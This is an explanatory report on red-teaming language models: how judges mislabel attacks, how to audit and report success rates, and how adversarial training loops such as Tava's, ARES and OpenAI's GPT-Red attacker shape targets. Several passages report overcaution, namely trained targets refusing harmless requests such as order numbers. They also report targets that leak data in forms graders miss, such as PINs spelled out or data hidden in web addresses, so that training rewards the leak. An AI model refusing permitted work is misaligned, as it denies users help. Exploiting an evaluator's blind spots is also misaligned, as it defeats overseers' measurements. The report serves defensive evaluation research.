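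The judge may still have missed some successes even if a check of the 100 sampled failures finds none. The upper bound of the Wilson interval would be 3.7%, or about seven of the 200 goals.

Auditing failures takes more work than auditing successes. A goal is a real failure only if every attempt failed, so checking 100 claimed failures with 50 attempts each means reading 5,000 transcripts. Sampling 100 single attempts would take much less work but would be nearly useless. If ten of the 200 failed goals each contain one leak, a random sample of 100 from the 10,000 attempts will miss all ten leaks about 90% of the time. A tester can instead sample whole goals, have a lenient model rank the attempts at each one, and ask people to read the most suspicious. The number of leaks they find is a minimum for the number missed.

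Prediction-powered inference, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application* teaches as part of a course chapter on red-teaming, is a general form of this calculation. It takes the judge's rate on everything and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the sample. In the example, each half of the goals gets half the weight:

0.50 + 0.5 × (−0.40) + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

The correction relies on random sampling. If the auditors pick the most striking successes, they will overestimate both precision and the corrected rate. If the search stopped at the first flag, the corrected rate also leaves out what the attacker might have achieved by continuing on the roughly 80 goals that ended on a false alarm.

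### What a report must state

A reader can repeat this arithmetic only if the report gives the ingredients. The example entries are for an invented PIN test.

| Item | Example of a usable entry |
| --- | --- |
| Judge and version | PIN-matching code, version 3, with the code attached |
| Whether the judge served as a reward | no; the attacker received scores from a separate model |
| Query budget | 20 messages per PIN, including practice |
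| Stopping rule | the search stops at the first leak that a person confirms |
| Unit of the rate | share of 400 PINs with at least one leak |
| Replay rate | five replays per attack, with the result for each attack |
| Audit result | real successes found in random samples of claimed successes and claimed failures, with the size of each sample |

Reporting that a judge used "default settings" doesn't describe it adequately. In the Strands Agents toolkit, the default evaluator runs on whichever model the user chose for the experiment, so two teams that both report the defaults may have used different judges.

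The target's configuration belongs in the report too. CAISI discovered from other evaluators' published transcripts that they ran a coding benchmark without internet access, while CAISI had been running it with access. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either setting. Published transcripts also help when someone finds a loophole later. After users of the same benchmark found that agents could read solutions in a project's history, they checked the public logs to see which results this had affected.

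Red teams have a reason to be more careful about publishing their transcripts, which contain working attacks. CAISI suggests that evaluators who can't publish everything share a representative subset, or at least their configurations and review methods. An outside reviewer with private access could also audit the full set.

The tester needs complete records. Chouldechova and colleagues often found that published definitions of the success rate were ambiguous and that the code for calculating it was missing. They note that these problems often cannot be corrected afterwards unless the experimenters logged their data in detail. For a red team, that means keeping every attempt, including failures, with its reply, scores and settings.

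An overall success rate should also be broken down by goal. The 57% average in CAISI's hijacking test covered both sending a harmless e-mail and stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom for them. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high one on the e-mail task.

Some tests don't need a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming often serves as an existence proof. To show that an agent can leak its PIN, a tester needs only one confirmed leak from a valid attack. The query budget and the audit of failures don't matter in that case.

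### Two reports with the same success rate

Suppose two companies each test a customer-service agent on 400 PINs, use the full query budget on every PIN, and report a success rate of 30%.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported success rate per PIN | 30% | 30% |
| Query budget per PIN | 10 | 100 |
| Final judge | code that never served as a reward | a language model that also rewarded the attacker |
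| Real successes in a random sample of 60 | 57 | 30 |
| Average replay rate of the real successes | 80% | 10% |

After correction for precision, the rates are 28.5% for A and 15% for B, with 95% ranges of 26% to 29% and 11% to 19%. So B leaked about half as many PINs, although its attacker had ten times as many attempts.

At the same budget, the gap would probably be wider. If B's attempts were independent and all its PINs equally hard to extract, 15% after 100 attempts would mean only 1.6% after ten. If some PINs leaked immediately and the rest never did, the rate after ten attempts would still be 15%. Readers could tell which case is closer only if the report gave the number of attempts before each success. Even then, the comparison assumes that both companies used the same success rule and equally strong attackers, and neither company audited its claimed failures.

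Chouldechova and colleagues describe a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the threat model, the goals, the definition of success and the way attempts are combined. Two rates are comparable if they estimate the same kind of probability and both estimates are valid. The rates for agents A and B fail the first condition because the agents' budgets differ, and the second because B's judge makes B's estimate invalid.

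A judge can distort a comparison between two systems even if it is equally accurate on both. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each system succeed half the time and the judge labels 80% of replies correctly for both, yet the expected success rates based on its labels are 60% and 46%. The judge must therefore catch 90% of real successes on the first system and count 30% of failures as successes, compared with 76% and 16% on the second. The researchers therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target and each attack method.

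In one published jailbreak study, changing the judge reversed which model appeared more vulnerable. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

### Published guidance

Official guidance on measurement mostly leaves out red-teaming. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that includes practices for analysing and reporting results. The draft covers automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. NAAIMES (2026), an international network on AI evaluation, published a best-practice document in July that excludes both red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

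Guides written for red teams describe the process in more detail. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has separate steps for keeping records, analysing results and reviewing the report with stakeholders. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides the work into eight phases, from planning to remediation, and emphasises reproducible findings and measurable outcomes.

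According to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, the reporting phase of the July draft includes the attack success rate, recall, the false-positive rate and pass@k. In red-teaming, pass@k would be the share of goals achieved at least once in k attempts. Recall is the judge's detection rate, which a tester can't estimate without looking at claimed failures. The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of claimed successes that are false. In the audit example, the false-positive rate is 30%, while 40% of claimed successes are false.

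NeuralTrust also says that the draft turns confirmed attacks into regression tests, which developers rerun after each change to the system. If a saved attack stops working, the developer has blocked it, but the agent may still be open to others. In CAISI's hijacking study, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted earlier attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded only 11% of the time. Staff then used some tasks to develop new attacks for the upgraded model and tried them on held-out tasks, where the best one succeeded 81% of the time.

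## Using the attacks to train the target

Developers often train the target to resist attacks labeled successful, so a wrong label changes the target as well as the report. Suppose a customer asks the PIN agent for an order number, the agent answers "4417", and the judge counts any four digits as a leaked PIN. Training the agent to resist this supposed attack teaches it to withhold order numbers.

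*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) describes such a training loop. For each attack that the judge labels a success, the loop pairs the target's real answer, marked as worse, with a short refusal of the same message, marked as better. Training on the pair makes the refusal more likely. If the real answer was harmless, the target learns to refuse a message it had handled correctly.

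The share of bad pairs depends on how rare real successes are. In Tava's runs, the judge accepted about 4% of attacks at the start of training and about 40% at the end. Nobody measured its errors, but suppose it catches 90% of real successes and wrongly accepts 2% of failures. About 46% of the accepted attacks would then be failures at the start, and about 3% at the end. A developer who can do only a few human checks should therefore use most of them on the earliest training data.

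A successful attack that the judge misses can also do damage. In reinforcement learning, the target earns a reward when the judge detects no leak. A target that spells out the PIN in words may earn that reward, and training then makes this kind of leak more common.

Training on attacks can make a target too cautious even when the labels are correct. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train a target on attacks mixed with ordinary tasks and with harmless requests that look dangerous. When they left out these harmless requests, the target refused 19% of safe prompts, up from 10%. Its safety rate on a jailbreak benchmark also rose from 97% to 99%, so anyone who looked only at that benchmark would have preferred the overcautious version.

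Tava checked for over-refusal with 56 harmless prompts, and the trained targets refused at most two more of them than before training. That rules out a general tendency to refuse. But the prompts were everyday instructions, and a target trained on false successes is more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble attacks.

### Why trained attackers lose variety

If most of the messages sent to the PIN agent present the request as part of a story, the agent will mainly learn to resist stories. Tava's two studies, both from November 2026, measure how quickly an attacker settles on one kind of message.

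In each iteration, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, or "behaviors", 1,536 in total. The target answers them, and the HarmBench classifier labels each answer a success or a failure. That label is the attacker's entire reward. After every two attacker updates, the target trains on up to 64 of the successful attacks.

To measure variety, Tava has the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. For each request, d is the average distance between the embeddings of its attacks, which measures how much they differ in meaning. The share of variety that the attacker retains is

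retention = (sum of d after training) / (sum of d before training)

A retention of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means a quarter of the spread is gone.

After 24 attacker updates, retention in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The success rate of the first attack on each request rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. The share of successful attacks that framed the request as fiction or a thought experiment grew from 14% to 63%. The attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. Among attacks of similar length, retention was about 0.7, so length explains some of the loss but probably not most of it.

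*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) looks for the cause by changing one part of the loop at a time.

| Run | Retention at iteration 12 | Retention at iteration 24 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target trains alongside the attacker | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Target stays frozen | 0.496 | 0.519 |
| Target trains, attacker learns at half the rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacker lost variety sooner against the frozen target, but by iteration 24 it had lost about as much against the target that kept training. Training the target therefore seems to delay the narrowing but not prevent it. The delay may be shorter than the table suggests, because there was only one run per setting. The two runs already differed by 0.16 after two iterations, when their settings were still identical. At iteration 12, three earlier runs with a co-trained target had retentions of 0.70, 0.76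 and 0.70, so this run's 0.891 is unusually high. Using the average of all four co-trained runs reduces the gap with the frozen target from 0.395 to 0.27.

Tava suspects that the attacks narrowed because the reward depends only on success. In all 72 attacker updates of the earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks on the same requests, so the reward favoured a narrower set from the first update. In the new runs, attacks that resembled a success from the previous iteration worked more often than others, by 13 to 14 percentage points in the first half of training. This advantage was about the same whether or not the target had just been updated. By the end, the most common four-word opening began at least 80% of the attacks in both the frozen and the co-trained run.

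These observations fit the explanation but don't prove it. Tava never changed the reward and didn't measure whether an update made the rewarded attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, attack types over-represented among successes were barely more likely than others to become more common in the next iteration, with correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01. A direct test would add a reward for variety and change nothing else in the loop.

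Some attacks could also do better because of how the classifier judges answers. If it marks fictional answers as successful when they give no real help, the attacker will converge on fiction for that reason, and all of Tava's measurements would look the same as if the fiction had worked. Tava lists this as an open possibility because nobody has labelled the answers by hand.

Training the target gave it little visible protection against this attacker. On all of the last 20 training pairs, the target favoured the intended answer more strongly after an update than the untrained target did. But attacks succeeded 57% to 65% of the time in the last four iterations, about as often as against the frozen target (51% to 67%). The target evidently learned its training examples without getting much better at resisting new attacks. Each update took only about 12 steps, so longer training might work better.

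Wallace and colleagues often saw a similar collapse in preliminary experiments with a single target. To prevent this, they trained GPT-Red against many targets, especially ones that resist different kinds of attack. Repeating one trick everywhere earns less reward when it fails on some targets, so the attacker has a reason to look for each target's own weakness. This remedy fits Tava's explanation because it changes which attacks earn the reward, but Tava always used one target at a time and so didn't test it.

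In a demonstration, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen targets, then replayed the attacks it had found for each target on the other eight. Some failed on the other targets, which shows that the attacker had adapted to individual targets. But an attacker that used only one narrow kind of attack on each target could produce the same result, so this doesn't show that the attacks on any single target were varied. The researchers did see varied attacks within the same scenario, but they judged this by reading the attacks and give no measure comparable to Tava's.

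### GPT-Red compared with human attackers

In its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from a 2025 contest on indirect prompt injection and were not part of GPT-Red's training. OpenAI ran the comparison on its own copy of the contest.

It is unclear what the two percentages measure. The announcement describes them as shares of scenarios. Wallace and colleagues instead compare average attack success rates, and give no percentages in the text of their paper. If 13% is the average for individual human attacks, people may together have broken many more than 13% of the scenarios. GPT-Red could also revise its attacks against the target before submitting one. A fair comparison would give both sides the same number of attempts and count successes in the same way.

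Without access to the target, an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants. With access, it did much better, and GPT-Red did better still. So GPT-Red's lead over the contestants comes partly from access to the target and only partly from its special training.

Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is generally better than people, who may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never explores. GPT-Red had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other prompt injections. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that it is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, which human attackers handle easily. OpenAI also gives it attacks that people devised and asks it to find variations.

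### How independent the evidence for GPT-5.6 is

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and then used GPT-Red to test the trained model. The table starts with the tests closest to the training.

| Test | What differs from the training | Attacks that GPT-5.6 resisted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | little | 99.95% |
| GPT-Red attacking GPT-5.6 in the contest scenarios | the scenarios | more than 96% |
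| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks in held-out datasets and domains | the strength of the attacks, or the tasks | from just over 50% to 89% |
| Human-written attacks from the contest | the attacker and the scenarios | 100%, after a correction |

The results in the third row look poor partly because OpenAI made that test hard. OpenAI measured how often each attack in a set from GPT-Red worked on a target, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for the test. MIT Technology Review gives a similar figure for some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks. More than 90% of them worked on GPT-5, and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6.

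The second row measures success per attempt, so it understates what a persistent attacker could do. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a remaining success rate of about 3.8% and notes that many attacks would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, 20 would give a 54% chance of at least one success.

#### Attacks from the same attacker

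Tests with GPT-Red show that the training achieved its immediate aim. GPT-Red's success rate in the contest scenarios fell with each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, although the earlier models had also trained on attacks from its precursors. The biggest published gain is on attacks that imitate the target's own reasoning, of which GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Outside researchers had independently found a very similar attack in a hackathon, which suggests that real adversaries could also find the weakness GPT-Red had found.

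GPT-Red was trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-Red can revise an attack during a test, but it has not been trained against GPT-5.6. In self-play, the target's advantage lasted only until the attacker found a new approach. An attack success rate below 4% therefore shows that GPT-5.6 can resist most attacks from this version of GPT-Red. To learn how long that advantage lasts, OpenAI would have to train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6 and test again.

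#### Held-out tasks

A target can also do well by memorising what attacks look like in familiar tasks. To test this, OpenAI held out one dataset in each domain, such as web search, and kept agentic coding out of the training. GPT-5.6 still resisted most attacks there, so at least part of what it learned carries over to tasks it had not trained on.

The attacks in these tests still came from GPT-Red. If it tends towards a particular style, as Tava's attackers did, that style will appear in the new domain too. Results on held-out tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 would resist a different attacker.

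#### Attacks by outside people

Testing with attacks that people wrote for the 2025 contest avoids this dependence on GPT-Red. When OpenAI replayed those attacks on GPT-5.6, the only reported success was the grading error that human inspection caught, so GPT-5.6 resisted every attack.

That single error matters because, against a target this robust, the grader's mistakes can determine the whole success rate. To confirm a result of zero, people would also have to read a sample of the attacks that the grader marked as failures.

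The contestants wrote their attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The gap between 5% and 96% in the experiment by Nasr and colleagues shows that fixed attacks are a weak test. The 100% is good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists known human attacks, but people who can study its replies may still find new attacks that work.

Another of OpenAI's tests uses Tensor Trust, a published collection of attacks on models that guard a password. Code checks whether the model outputs "Access Granted", so neither GPT-Red nor a model grader affects the verdict. GPT-5.6 did better on it than GPT-5.1. This is the most independent of the published comparisons, though it too uses fixed attacks, and OpenAI ran it.

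#### What the developer's own graders can hide

OpenAI built the attacker and the target, and its graders scored most of the tests. A weakness in a grader can therefore affect every stage. Suppose the grader doesn't recognise a leak when the agent hides private data in a web address. GPT-Red gets no reward for such leaks, so it stops producing attacks that cause them, and they never enter the training data. The target can then leak in this way without penalty, and a test with the same grader will count each leak as successful resistance.

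The leaks that the grader misses also distort comparisons between successive models. The trend would still be right if the grader missed the same share of leaks in every model, but training teaches each new model to avoid the leaks that the grader detects, so the leaks that remain are increasingly ones the grader misses. Outside attackers would help only if someone other than the grader, or code that searches for the private data itself, also judged the results.

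The opposite error, in which the grader counts harmless behaviour as a leak, should show up as over-refusal. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its normal abilities and that the company tested it for over-refusal, but the announcement gives no figures for this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an update to the model's safety report, covers versions released for ChatGPT in August. In a test using known prompt injections hidden in connected apps, the new GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack. But GPT-5.5 Instant had also scored 100% and GPT-5.3 Instant 99.8%, so this test can no longer show much improvement.

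The August models did about as well as recent predecessors against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. This is expected if their robustness comes mainly from GPT-Red, which had little training in such attacks. OpenAI reports the worst case over many attempts and notes that both the model and the grader must then withstand every attack. It calls these results "directional rather than definitive".

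### When the target and its reward model share a blind spot

Many training methods teach the target to give answers that a reward model scores highly, but the reward model also has weaknesses. Liang and colleagues designed ARES to find and repair failures in both models.

| | Reward model gives the harmful answer a low score | Reward model gives the harmful answer a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
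| Target refuses | no failure | only the reward model fails |
| Target gives a harmful answer | only the target fails | both fail |

An ordinary loop can correct a target's failure if the reward model recognizes it. The attacker finds a message that gets a harmful answer, the reward model scores the answer low, and training makes that answer less likely. But suppose the PIN agent spells out the PIN in words and the reward model rates the reply as polite and helpful. The developer may add the attacker's message to the training data, but each time the agent leaks the PIN during training, the high score makes the leak more likely. If the reward model also judges the attacks, the loop never records the leak as a successful attack.

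ARES first searches for all three kinds of failure. A language model called the safety mentor combines a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into an attack. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one. The reward model scores both answers, which can expose a weakness even if the target refuses. The target also answers the attack, and a separate judge model rates its reply from 0 (safe) to 5. Combinations that expose failures become more likely in later attacks.

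The repair starts by training the reward model on the cases where it gave the higher score to a harmful answer. The target then trains on the attacks that worked against it, with the repaired reward model providing the scores. If the target trained first, it would learn from the same scores that had rewarded the harmful answers.

Liang and colleagues tested ARES on a small target with 1.7 billion parameters. The share of attacks that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% in a second search after it. On HarmBench, the share of completely safe replies rose from 75% to 95%.

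Their results also suggest that repairing the reward model helps. When they repaired only the target, using 3,000 successful attacks, it gave safe replies to 86% of HarmBench requests. The full method reached 91% with only 2,000 examples. But these figures come from separate experiments, so other differences may contribute to the gap.

The most independent evidence comes from RewardBench, a published test of whether a reward model prefers the correct one of two prepared answers. The reward model's accuracy on a difficult set of harmful requests rose from 78.7% to 94.8% after the repair. Its accuracy on harmless requests that look dangerous fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%, which suggests that the repaired model scored refusals a little too high.

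The other results depend on the judge. Liang and colleagues argue that ARES avoids circularity because the judge only helps find failures, while the repaired reward model trains the target. But a model judge with the same rubric also decides which replies count as safe in the final tests. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's blind spots limit what ARES can find. The target, the reward model, the judge and the main safety mentor are all based on Qwen models, which makes shared blind spots more plausible.

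Three security researchers checked 100 of the judge's verdicts. They agreed with every "safe" label and 96% of the "unsafe" ones, and a judge from another model family, DeepSeek, gave similar results. These checks make frequent errors unlikely, but the sample is too small to rule out rare ones. It also came from the search before the repair. If the target learned during the repair to give harmful answers that both the reward model and the judge accept, those answers would count as safe in the final tests. People would have to read a sample of the repaired target's "safe" replies to find them.
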